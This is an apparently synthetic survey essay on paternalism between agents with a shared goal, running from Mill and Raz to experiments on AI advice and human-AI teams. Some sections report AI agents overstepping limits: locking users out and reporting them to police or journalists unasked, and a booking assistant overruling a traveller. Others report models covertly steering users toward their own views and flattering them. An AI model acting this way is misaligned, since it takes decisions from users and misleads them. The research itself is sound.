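Mill gives two reasons in *On Liberty* (1859) for leaving adults to run their own lives. He argues that a person cares about his own well-being far more than almost anyone else does, and that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit his case. Mill concludes that when the public interferes in purely personal matters, it will probably do so "wrongly, and in the wrong place".

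A shared goal removes the first reason, since the adviser cares about the patient's recovery as much as he does. A capability gap weakens the second, but only if she is also reasonably good at judging the things he knows best. Suppose the right treatment has to work and be one he can live with. The adviser is right about what works 95% of the time, and the patient is right 60% of the time. He is right about what he can live with 95% of the time, while she guesses and is right half the time. If the errors are independent, he gets both right in 57% of cases and she does in 47.5%. So if they can't talk, he should decide, even though she knows much more medicine.

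If the patient tells the specialist what he can live with and she then chooses, they get both the medical question and his feelings right 90% of the time. If she chooses without asking him, she still does better than he would alone, provided she is right about his feelings more than 60% of the time. Mill's argument is therefore strong when the specialist has just met the patient but weak when she has known him for years.

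Mill thinks others may offer advice and even force it on someone's attention, as long as that person makes the final decision. He also warns that independent people will rebel against anyone who controls their private lives. He says coarse behaviour became fashionable under Charles II as a reaction to the Puritans' intolerance. Overriding a patient who disagrees about means can likewise make him openly resist treatment that he would have accepted after another conversation.

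In *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill, one about consequences and one about the absolute value of free choice. Arguments about consequences can establish only a presumption against interfering. An adviser with a good enough record could overcome that presumption, but her record is irrelevant to an argument that free choice matters whatever its results.

### Correcting mistaken means

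Research on irrational behaviour has encouraged some people to defend paternalism more openly. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) describes three camps. Coercive paternalists think the findings greatly strengthen the case for mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists use them to justify "nudges", such as warnings and automatic enrolment, that leave people free to choose. Antipaternalists don't think the findings justify either conclusion.

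Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism in *Against Autonomy*. She argues that people often reason so badly about how to achieve their long-term aims that they defeat those aims, and that the state may then stop them. Smoking is a central example, because most smokers would rather live longer than smoke. She would allow a ban only if it works, does more good than harm and is the most efficient way to achieve its purpose.

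To apply this test to the adviser, suppose the right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. The patient chooses correctly 60% of the time and the adviser 95%. If she overrides him, the expected payoff rises by 35, from 60 to 95.

A nudge might achieve most of this gain without force. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. Suppose the hospital schedules whatever the adviser recommends unless the patient objects. If he accepts the recommendation 80% of the time and otherwise uses his own judgment, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88, assuming he is no more likely to object when she is wrong. Force would then add only 7. Under Conly's conditions, an adviser with a good nudge available will rarely need to override anyone.

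Some nudges raise a separate problem because they exploit poor reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. An adviser who always chooses the first wording tells the truth but takes advantage of a flaw in the patient's reasoning. Telling people about a nudge can reduce this problem without making the nudge useless. The encyclopedia cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default option influenced people just as much after they learned why it was there.

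Oliver (2023), in *The authors of our own lives*, questions policymakers' confidence in paternalistic measures, even mild ones. One danger is that someone who seems to have chosen the wrong means may have an aim the observer has missed. The hotel-booking assistant that overruled a traveller in a wheelchair made this error.

### Whether an accurate judgment can insult

Other objections to paternalism apply even when the adviser is right. Jonathan Quong argued in 2011 that paternalism is presumptively wrong because it treats an adult as unable to pursue his own good effectively, and so denies his status as a free and equal citizen. An adviser who shares the patient's goal can still insult him this way, because the insult is to his ability to pursue that goal.

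Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, replies that people can have equal moral status without making equally good decisions. If the patient really is right only 60% of the time, an adviser who acts on that fact acts on a justified belief. The adviser also need not think that the patient is unable to reason, since everyone makes mistakes in reasoning.

Turner concedes that people may look down on someone an official has judged incompetent, and that "I can do better for you" may conceal "I am better than you". A rule that every patient must wait a day before refusing surgery would avoid singling anyone out. Quong objects that such general rules ignore differences between people, but Turner thinks they are less stigmatizing and more respectful than assessing each individual.

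A large capability gap supports Turner's reply because it makes the adviser's judgment easier to justify. Quong may be right about the insult, but he accepts that large enough benefits can outweigh it, so it would count against the gain of 35 without ruling out an override.

Seana Shiffrin's objection is harder to answer by pointing to the adviser's record. In a 2000 article on contract law, Shiffrin argued that a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is legitimately his to control, because she considers hers superior. On this view, being right more often is no defence, since the claim to better judgment is part of what makes the act paternalistic. *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* gives a similar definition, in which one person takes over a matter within another's sphere out of distrust of that person's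 agency and concern for their good.

On these accounts, it matters whose decision it is. The patient has the right to decide on his treatment because it is his body. But neither of two joint owners of a house has the right to choose its colour alone, and a scientist who knows how to make a dangerous virus has no right to decide alone to expose everyone else to it. Overriding a partner in a joint decision may still be unfair, but it does not take away a decision that belonged to the partner alone.

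### When following orders serves a person's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explains how someone could have a duty to obey an adviser without giving up his own goals. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions that Raz requires of a legitimate authority:

- The person acts better on the reasons he already has if he tries to follow the authority's orders than if he does not.
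- On the matter in question, acting on those reasons well is more important than deciding for himself.
- The authority bases its orders on its own attempt to weigh his reasons.

The adviser meets the first condition if following her raises the patient's chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 95%. She meets the third if she tries to work out what serves his recovery, as someone with the same goal would. Whether she meets the second depends on the decision. It might be reasonable for him to follow her orders about a drug's dose but not about whom to marry, even if she could predict happy marriages just as accurately.

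Raz sets this limit because he thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives by committing themselves to projects and relationships. A marriage may be right for someone partly because he chose it. If so, there was no complete answer for the adviser to know before he chose, and getting 95% of other questions right would not show that she could supply one.

Raz revised the theory in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), adding that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. If the patient can't reliably tell whether the adviser meets the three conditions, she has no authority over him, however good her record is. Her authority therefore depends on evidence about her goals and reliability, which also helps to persuade him. Kirby points out that Raz elsewhere seems to let governments act on truths about the good life that citizens reject, and argues that the two views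 are inconsistent.

If an adviser meets every condition, the patient has a duty to follow her orders, but that does not establish that she may force him to.

### When choosing is part of the goal

The calculation that favours an override assumes that the patient cares only about getting the right treatment, but he may also care about choosing it himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that whether paternalism leaves someone better off is a mostly factual question if his good consists of things like health and income. If his good also includes making his own decisions, an override takes away part of it. Mill says that a man's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode".

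An adviser with the same goal must then count the value of choosing as he does:

| Worth of choosing for himself | Total if he decides | Total if she decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 95 |
| 20 | 80 | 95 |
| 50 | 110 | 95 |

The override gains 35, so she should override him if choosing for himself is worth less than that to him, such as 20, but not if it is worth more, such as 50.

A more capable adviser can raise this threshold only to 40, because even an adviser who never made a mistake would gain only what his own mistakes lose. If choosing for himself is worth 50, no improvement in the adviser would justify an override. Higher stakes could justify one. If the right treatment were worth 200, overriding him would gain 70, which is more than 50. How often the weaker agent makes mistakes, and how much those mistakes lose, can therefore matter more than the size of the capability gap.

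One difficulty is that the adviser has to estimate what choosing is worth to him, and they may disagree about that number instead. In an assistance game, it would be part of θ, which only the person sees at first. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that choosing is worth 20 to him and a 30% chance that it is worth 50. The average is 29, so overriding him without asking gains 35 − 29 = 6 on average. If she could ask him and override him only when the answer was 20, she would gain 0.7 × (35 − 20) = 10.5 on average.

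She may be unable to tell from his refusal how much the choice is worth to him, because he may be overrating his own judgment. If he thinks he is right 90% of the time, he believes an override would gain only 5, so he will refuse it even if choosing is worth just 20 to him. Economists have measured how much people will give up to keep control, but she couldn't work out from an average in their experiments what this choice is worth to this patient.

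People also differ in what they value about choosing. Richard Arneson, whom Begon quotes, points out that someone's settled values may include deciding on impulse. An adviser who wanted to protect only that person's careful decisions would misunderstand the person's goal.

### The kind master

The adviser might try to preserve the value of choosing by stepping in only when the patient's choice differs from hers. Suppose there are two treatments, and the adviser's errors are independent of the patient's. They will disagree 41% of the time, and she will be right in 93% of those cases. Each intervention gains about 85 on average, well above the 50 that the choice is worth to him. If he loses that 50 only when she steps in, the average total is 95 + 0.59 × 50 = 124.5, compared with 110 if he always decides.

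The philosopher Philip Pettit would deny that the patient keeps any freedom under this arrangement. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in his choices at will, even if they never use it. The slave of a kind master may spend every day as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Similarly, the patient's choice stands only when the adviser agrees with it. If that makes the choice worthless to him, the total falls from 124.5 to 95, and letting him decide is better again.

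On Pettit's view, an adviser who could operate without a patient's permission dominates him even if she never does. Their shared goal makes her unlikely to abuse her power, but it gives him no control over it. He needs a check she can't set aside, such as a court-enforced right to refuse treatment.

Pettit objects to a gap in power. A surgeon who knows far more than a patient but can't operate without his signature does not dominate him through that knowledge alone. The proposed remedy is a legal right to refuse, but if no court or other institution could restrain the stronger agent, that right protects the weaker one only as long as the stronger one chooses to respect it.

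### Benefits that a person has refused

Weighing the choice against welfare also troubles people who think that no gain in welfare can justify taking away someone's right to choose. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) distinguishes the argument that paternalism does more harm than good from the argument that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its results. Feinberg held the second view, and denied that interference with a person's sovereignty over himself could ever be trivial. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) explains that Feinberg thought a benefit someone would not voluntarily seek is never a good reason for a criminal law that forces it on him.

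*Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (Parry 2026) gives a new account of why refusal has this force. Competent people have the right to control how others may use their bodies and property, and Parry thinks they have a similar right to control how others may use their own good. According to the summary of Parry's 2024 talk on the argument, once someone rejects a beneficial intervention, others may not justify their actions by its benefits to that person.

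In the worked example, Parry's view removes the gain of 35 from the adviser's side rather than adding a value for choosing to the patient's side, because the patient has refused the benefits that make up that gain. A more reliable adviser or a higher stake would therefore make no difference. If the patient's illness were infectious, the adviser could still appeal to the danger to other people.

A shared goal creates a problem for this view. The adviser wants the patient to recover as much as he does, so she might claim to be operating for the sake of her own goal. If that were enough, anyone who cared about him could get around his refusal by citing their own distress. The right is useful between agents with a shared goal only if it excludes both his stake in his recovery and the adviser's as reasons for overriding him.

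The main difficulty with this view is that it can require an adviser to let someone die because of a mistake. Suppose a competent patient wants to live but refuses a harmless pill that would save him because he wrongly believes it is useless. His adviser may explain the mistake and urge him to reconsider, but if he still refuses, she has to let him die. *Paternalism and Exclusion* criticises the strategy of excluding a person's well-being as a reason for acting, and proposes an alternative that does not exclude it. Arneson once defended a strict ban on paternalism but later abandoned it.

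### Proposals for a caring superior

Some writers hope to make a much more capable AI safe by having it care about people. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing proposes instructing a superintelligence, an AI that vastly outperforms people, to love humanity. The AI would love everyone equally, as friends and family love each other, and would have compassion for people in need. Prinzing cites studies in which people treated concern for the other's well-being, for the other's own sake, as essential to love, and also associated love with trust, honesty and respect.

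Prinzing considers building an AI that loves people more practical than Yudkowsky's proposal to work out what people would wish for if they knew more. An AI could learn from real loving relationships, but there are no examples of these idealized wishes for it to study. A loving AI would also refuse to help one person destroy another, because it would love them both.

Loving someone is different from sharing their goal. In one of Prinzing's examples, Bea wants a house by the sea, but Abe, who loves her, might not give it to her because he thinks it would not be in her interests. If Bea would want the house even after learning everything Abe knows, they disagree about ends. A loving AI could therefore practise ends paternalism (overriding someone's goals for their own good), which a shared goal rules out.

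Prinzing argues that autonomy is an important part of well-being, so a loving AI would be strongly averse to imposing its own idea of a good life. This helps only if the AI gives autonomy enough weight, as in the example where choosing is worth either 20 or 50. Prinzing also considers a religious zealot who forcibly converts someone out of sincere concern, and replies that the zealot has false beliefs about well-being, while a superintelligence should have better ones. But if true beliefs about well-being were all that mattered, a well-informed AI would also be justified in using force. The AI therefore has to respect a person's refusal even when it is right about what would be good for them.

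Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, spoke at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, because a mother with her baby was the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, rejected this framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

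Comparing an AI to a mother and people to her baby shows how a weaker being can influence a stronger one that cares about it. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed. But the baby doesn't decide what she does next, and a good mother overrides a small child many times a day. Mill put the burden of proof on those who would interfere with an adult, but reversed it for children. An AI that regarded people as its children would reverse it for adults too. Parents also expect to hand over control as their children grow up, whereas the gap between people and an AI might widen if the AI kept improving. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, observes that such treatment often offends even children's dignity.

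Recent work on AI that helps people live well puts more emphasis on who decides what living well means. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should aim to support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. Flourishing can include health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships, and what it involves varies between people and cultures. The paper warns that a system with hidden values could push users toward a narrow idea of the good life and present this as kindness.

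Laukkonen and colleagues would let individuals and communities choose the goals a system pursues. A user might want an assistant that simply follows instructions, or one that encourages long-term development. They call the second kind "consented guidance" if the user authorizes it, and "technocratic imposition" if someone else defines or enforces the user's higher goals. They also want many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution chooses the goals for everyone.

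Consent does not settle every case, because people change their minds. A gambler may ask an assistant on Monday to block betting sites, then order it on Saturday night to unblock them. Obeying the second order defeats the purpose of the first, while refusing it overrides what he wants now. He could avoid some of this conflict by deciding on Monday how the block can be cancelled, for instance only a day after he asks. Communities raise a similar problem, since a goal that most members choose may still be imposed on someone who voted against it. Letting each member choose a different assistant would protect that person better than a vote.

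## How often people and AI systems override others, and what control is worth

Some experiments measure how often people restrict someone else's choices when they gain nothing by it. Others measure how much money people give up to make a decision themselves, which gives a rough idea of what they lose when a helper decides for them.

### Helpers who impose their own ideals

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, had 303 people in a Cologne laboratory decide which options a later participant could choose from. One menu offered nothing now and €15 in six months, €2 now and €9 later, or €4 now and €2 later. Each person could leave all three options available or remove one or two, and their own pay didn't depend on what they did. They could also send the later participant a message or mark an option as a bad idea, so nobody had to remove an option to express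 an opinion about it.

The helpers removed the least patient option in 33% of decisions, the middle one in 12% and the most patient one in 5%. About 38% never removed anything, while 45% consistently imposed a minimum level of patience. They removed an option more often if choosing it meant giving up more money in total. Most believed their restrictions made the other person better off.

When Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week, so that no option paid out immediately, the helpers imposed slightly more patience. A wish to protect people from the temptation of immediate cash therefore probably doesn't explain their choices. Removing an option also couldn't spare anyone a struggle with temptation, because the other participants ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked one that remained.

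The helpers paid some attention to what others wanted. They were stricter with people who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than with people who were content to be impatient. When they knew less about the other person, they relied on their own preferences. The more patient helpers were stricter, which is the opposite of what we would expect if helpers were trying to save others from weaknesses they had themselves.

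Helpers also wrongly expected others to choose much as they themselves would. As a result, strict and lenient helpers expected their restrictions to affect about the same number of people, and strict helpers underestimated how many people they were overriding.

Such helpers may believe that they share the other person's goal. To a patient helper who assumes that everyone would rather wait for €15, removing the €4 option seems to correct a mistake about how to reach that goal. But if the other person cares more about having money now, removing the option imposes a different goal on them. Being better at arithmetic wouldn't tell the helper how much the other person wants money today.

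The sums were small, but participants' choices in the laboratory predicted their support for real paternalistic policies that would affect only other people. For example, lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

### The price of control

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people value making a decision themselves, apart from its results. Participants could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to a partner. They first named the lowest effort they would require from the partner to hand over control. At that effort level, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive.

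Later, the participants saw the possible payoffs from keeping control and from handing it over as two lotteries, with no decision attached, and said how much certain money each lottery was worth to them. If they had cared only about money, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the lottery from handing over control about 17% more, so they had been giving up money to keep control.

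Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found a similar effect in *The Control Premium*. Their participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately reported how likely they thought each was to succeed. Going by these estimates alone, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence doesn't explain this, because the comparison uses each person's own estimates, though it would lead people to keep control even more often.

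A helper who counts only outcomes will miss this value. In the earlier example, the right treatment is worth 100 and the adviser chooses correctly 95% of the time, so letting her decide is worth 95. If the patient would give up 15% of that to decide for himself, control is worth about 14 to him. Whether an override is good for him then depends on how often he chooses correctly:

| Patient is right | Gain if only outcomes count | Gain after subtracting the value of control |
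|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 5 | −9 |
| 80% of the time | 15 | 1 |
| 60% of the time | 35 | 21 |

An adviser who ignored the value of control would override him in all three cases, and would make him worse off in the first. Her error does the most damage when he is nearly as good at choosing as she is. A premium of this size would not protect someone far less capable from being overridden.

But these experiments involved modest sums, and nobody took a decision away by force. Control over an operation on one's own body may be worth far more than 15%. In similar experiments, teams that reached decisions smoothly placed little or no value on control, while teams with internal conflicts valued it very highly.

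### When users hand over the decision

Many people now ask AI systems for advice on personal choices. Studies of these systems can show how often an assistant takes over or steers a decision, and how people react. They can't show that a capability gap alone caused the behaviour, because a difference in goals might also explain it. Nobody has shown that any system tested so far shares its users' goals exactly.

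Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, and for users who handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. The ratings for the last two worked roughly as follows:

| Level | Moral judgments | Personal decisions |
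|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the assistant's opinion but keeps authority | The user asks for direction on minor decisions |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks the assistant to judge right and wrong | The user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

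Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The rates of severe risk for the other two kinds were each between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

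In some of the severe conversations about relationships, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or what they should do. The assistant called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and said when to send them. Users rarely disputed its moral judgments. The assistant did not override these users, because they had asked it to judge or decide.

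The ratings measure the potential for harm, not harm itself. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor who both explains a patient's illness and controls access to the medicine. She could mislead the patient, but whether she does harm depends on how she uses her position. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of the users who acted against their values sent messages drafted by Claude and regretted it immediately. The true rates may be higher, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

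Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was much lower when there were signs that users had acted against their values. An assistant trained to earn immediate approval could therefore learn to take over decisions in ways that users later regret.

Some users also press an assistant to decide for them. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models respond to this and other kinds of pressure, using simulated users in conversations of up to six turns. One user was choosing between a stable job with few prospects and an offer in another city. The new job offered a better career but meant more expensive housing and less time with family and friends.

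OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra first suggested a way to weigh these considerations and asked questions about them. When the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." After the user challenged this, the model admitted it had been too certain and went back to discussing the tradeoffs.

In tests concerning users' agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56% of cases and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 44%. The averages for the whole benchmark were higher, at 69% and 53%. These results don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult. In a sample of the conversations, reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme 71% of the time.

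A model that gives a verdict isn't always failing its user, since someone who has thought about a decision for weeks may want another party to settle it. But the right answer about the job offer depends on how much the user values a career compared with being near family. The user knows this better, however much information the model has about careers and housing.

### Advice that leans toward the model's view or the user's

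An assistant can also influence a decision without making it. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in a new conversation, a user said which side they were leaning toward and asked for help thinking the question through.

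Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores meaning support for the model's own side. Each model answered users who leaned toward its side and users who leaned toward the other. If a model's replies score +4 when the user agrees with it and −2 when the user disagrees, the average, 1, measures the influence of the model's own view, and half the difference, 3, measures the influence of the user's leaning.

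The table shows these two measures for questions about public policy. The last column covers all 220 questions and shows how often the model revealed that it had its own view when its reply criticized the user's position.

| Model | Pull of the model's view | Pull of the user's leaning | Policy replies with no verdict | Critical replies that reveal a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
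| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

Three of the models mostly followed the user, two usually declined to give a verdict, and Grok argued hardest for its own view. Grok's replies on student debt all began with "No", whichever side the user favored. But when a user asked for the best argument for one side, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that how much a model steers its users depends on its training, not on a limit to its abilities, so a more capable model will not necessarily steer people more.

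All the models pushed their own views more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy. Across all the questions, they criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies if the user leaned against the model's side and 16% if the user leaned toward it. In 85% of the critical replies, they did not reveal that they had a view. This makes it harder for a user to correct for the slant the way the patient in the dosing example did, by subtracting a known bias from his adviser's report.

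The researchers could examine the internal activity of three models, and in each they found a pattern that distinguished views the model agreed with from views it didn't. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the three, which is good evidence that the model's own position caused the slant.

None of this shows that the advice was bad. When users asked whether a small team should run a web service on Kubernetes, a complex system for managing software, Qwen strongly recommended a simpler managed platform whichever option they leaned toward. If a user only wants the service to run reliably, this is advice about how to achieve that goal, and a good adviser shouldn't change it to match the user's first idea.

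An assistant that agrees too readily makes the opposite mistake of not using its knowledge. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the effects of such agreement with 1,510 participants. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an AI assistant for about three minutes.

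The assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, talking to it reduced the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a conversation, and the conversation reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the assistant also made people slightly more accurate.

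A second version of the assistant had instructions to make participants feel confident in their leaning. It was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument. With this version, the gap was about the same as with no conversation, so the extra flattery removed the effect of the advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and allow for it. Suppose a user is 60% sure that a plan is good, and the assistant endorses good plans 80% of the time and bad ones 50% of the time. If the user knows this, an endorsement should raise their confidence only to 71%, while an objection should lower it to 38%. A user who thinks the assistant endorses only 20% of bad plans would become 86% sure after an endorsement. In line with this explanation, the conversations narrowed the gap between opposing choices more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it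 less.

The participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful and were 1.5 points less likely to want the same chatbot again. This is somewhat reassuring about the thumbs-up ratings in real conversations, because the experiment assigned the two versions at random, while the ratings came from people who chose to give them. But the experiment used three-minute conversations about fairly ordinary decisions, so we can infer little from its average result about the worst conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, in which users built up beliefs about persecution over dozens of exchanges while the assistant kept confirming them.

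### Acting unasked for a good cause

Advice leaves the decision to the user, but an AI agent that can send email and run commands can override the user. Anthropic described an example in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Testers gave the model access to a computer, told it to take initiative and put it in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong. It frequently took drastic steps, such as locking the users out of systems or sending evidence to journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

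In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used staged cases of misconduct to study such behaviour in several models. Model families varied widely in how often they reported the misconduct to outsiders. Instructions to act morally made reporting much more common. Making the task more complex, or giving the model more tools and a detailed procedure to follow, made it less common. Designers can therefore reduce these overrides by giving an agent clear alternatives, without making it less capable.

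Acting on partial evidence is especially risky when real wrongdoing is rare. Suppose 10,000 companies use an agent and ten of them are committing fraud. If the agent reports 90% of the guilty companies and 1% of the innocent ones, it will report nine guilty companies and about 100 innocent ones, so only about 8% of its reports will be correct. If better reasoning reduced false alarms to one in 10,000 innocent companies, about 90% would be correct. But better reasoning can't replace missing facts, so an agent that has seen only half of a company's accounts may still find a legitimate payment suspicious.

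An agent that reports a real fraudster opposes someone with different goals. But if the company is innocent and both the agent and its user want honest accounts, a false report overrides a user who shares the agent's goal. Asking the user about the payment first could prevent this, though it would give a guilty user time to destroy the evidence.

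## How unequal teams perform in experiments

Two agents who share a goal can do worse together than the better one would do alone, even if neither overrides the other. Researchers have found this in pairs of people, in people working with AI systems and in teams of AI agents. A capability gap can cause it when the team gives its better judge too little weight, when one member's information doesn't reach another, or when the stronger agent chooses a plan that the weaker one can't carry out. These problems need different remedies, so it matters which one an experiment has detected.

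### Pairs of people judging faint images

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two displays, each for less than a tenth of a second. Each display held six striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person first decided alone which display contained the odd patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer, and then both learned the correct answer.

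A person's sensitivity, *s*, measures how quickly their answers become reliable as the odd patch gets easier to see. The researchers compared four accounts of what a pair might do with its disagreements. Each implies a limit on the pair's sensitivity, which the table works out for a stronger member with a sensitivity of 1:

| How the pair settle a disagreement | Pair's sensitivity | Weaker member at 0.6 | Weaker member at 0.3 |
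|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Follow the member with the better record | The larger of *s*₁ and *s*₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compare how confident they are | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Share what each saw and how reliable it is | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) | 1.17 | 1.04 |

Only the third account, comparing confidence, fitted all the results. It implies that a pair outperforms its stronger member only if the weaker member has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger member's sensitivity. On images that the stronger member gets right 84% of the time, a partner with 60% of that member's sensitivity would raise the pair's accuracy to 87%, while a partner with 30% would lower it to 82%.

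In the first experiment, partners had fairly similar sensitivities, and pairs did better on average than their better member. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one or both partners' images on some trials. Pairs still gained from talking when both partners had the same amount of noise, but they didn't reliably gain when only one partner had it. When the weaker partner had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the stronger partner alone.

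Two further experiments tested what the gain depends on. Pairs who saw each other's answers but couldn't talk did not outperform their better member, even though they were told the right answer after every trial. Pairs who could talk outperformed their better member even without being told the right answer.

The 41% threshold arises because a person's stated confidence doesn't show how reliable their perception is. Suppose each person perceives a signal *x* with a random error of standard deviation σ, so that their sensitivity *s* is proportional to 1/σ. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, propose that people express their confidence as the ratio *x*/σ. A listener then can't tell whether a confident partner saw a strong signal or has reliable perception. If the pair add their two ratios, the strength of the total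 is proportional to *s*₁ + *s*₂ and its error has a standard deviation of √2, which gives the formula in the third row.

A better rule would multiply each person's ratio by their sensitivity before adding the results, which gives the formula in the fourth row. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the weaker member's confidence should count only 30% as much as the stronger member's. Confidence already reflects some of the difference in skill, because people who see badly are usually less sure, but not enough of it.

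The harm is limited in this model. Even a partner who saw nothing useful would lower the pair's sensitivity only to 0.71 and its accuracy on the same images from 84% to 76%. The second experiment was also a hard test for unequal pairs. The noise changed from trial to trial and nobody had told the participants about it, so they couldn't learn when to discount a partner.

### Treating unequal partners as equals

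In a similar task in Denmark, Iran and China, participants gave their own and their partner's opinions nearly equal weight, however much their skill differed. They did so even when they received explicit feedback about the difference or could earn money by making more accurate joint decisions.

*Making better decisions in groups* calls this habit equality bias and suggests that it may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for difficult decisions. Members of small groups also tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which makes differences in ability even harder to see. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments by Koriat in which even pairs of equals did worse together because they kept relying on confidence when it pointed to the wrong answer.

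Equal weighting is more harmful when the capability gap is wide. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions and toss a coin whenever they disagree. Their joint accuracy will be the average of their individual accuracies. Partners who are right 80% and 76% of the time lose 2 percentage points compared with always following the better one, but partners at 95% and 60% lose 17.5. The loss is always half the difference in accuracy, so it grows as the better partner improves, even if the pair still settles disagreements by coin toss.

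The weaker partner may have noticed something useful, so following the better one isn't always best. An ideal listener would adopt another person's estimate in full only if that person knew everything the listener knew. But people who average their estimates out of politeness can lose far more accuracy than the weaker partner's knowledge adds.

### People working with AI systems

Whether people gain from working with AI also seems to depend on who is better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat people by roughly half a standard deviation when they were better alone, but did worse than the AI by about as much when the AI was better alone.

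Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34% of cases, and the person will be right in only about a fifth of those. A person with the final say can therefore improve on the AI only by recognising that fifth. If the person were the better judge, they would do better to keep their own answer in most disagreements, though the AI can still help by prompting them to look again.

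The experiments in this review date from January 2020 to June 2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so combinations that do worse than the AI alone may now be more common. But newer results still vary by task. Giacchetta and colleagues, for example, found that AI predictions helped people with images but not with emails.

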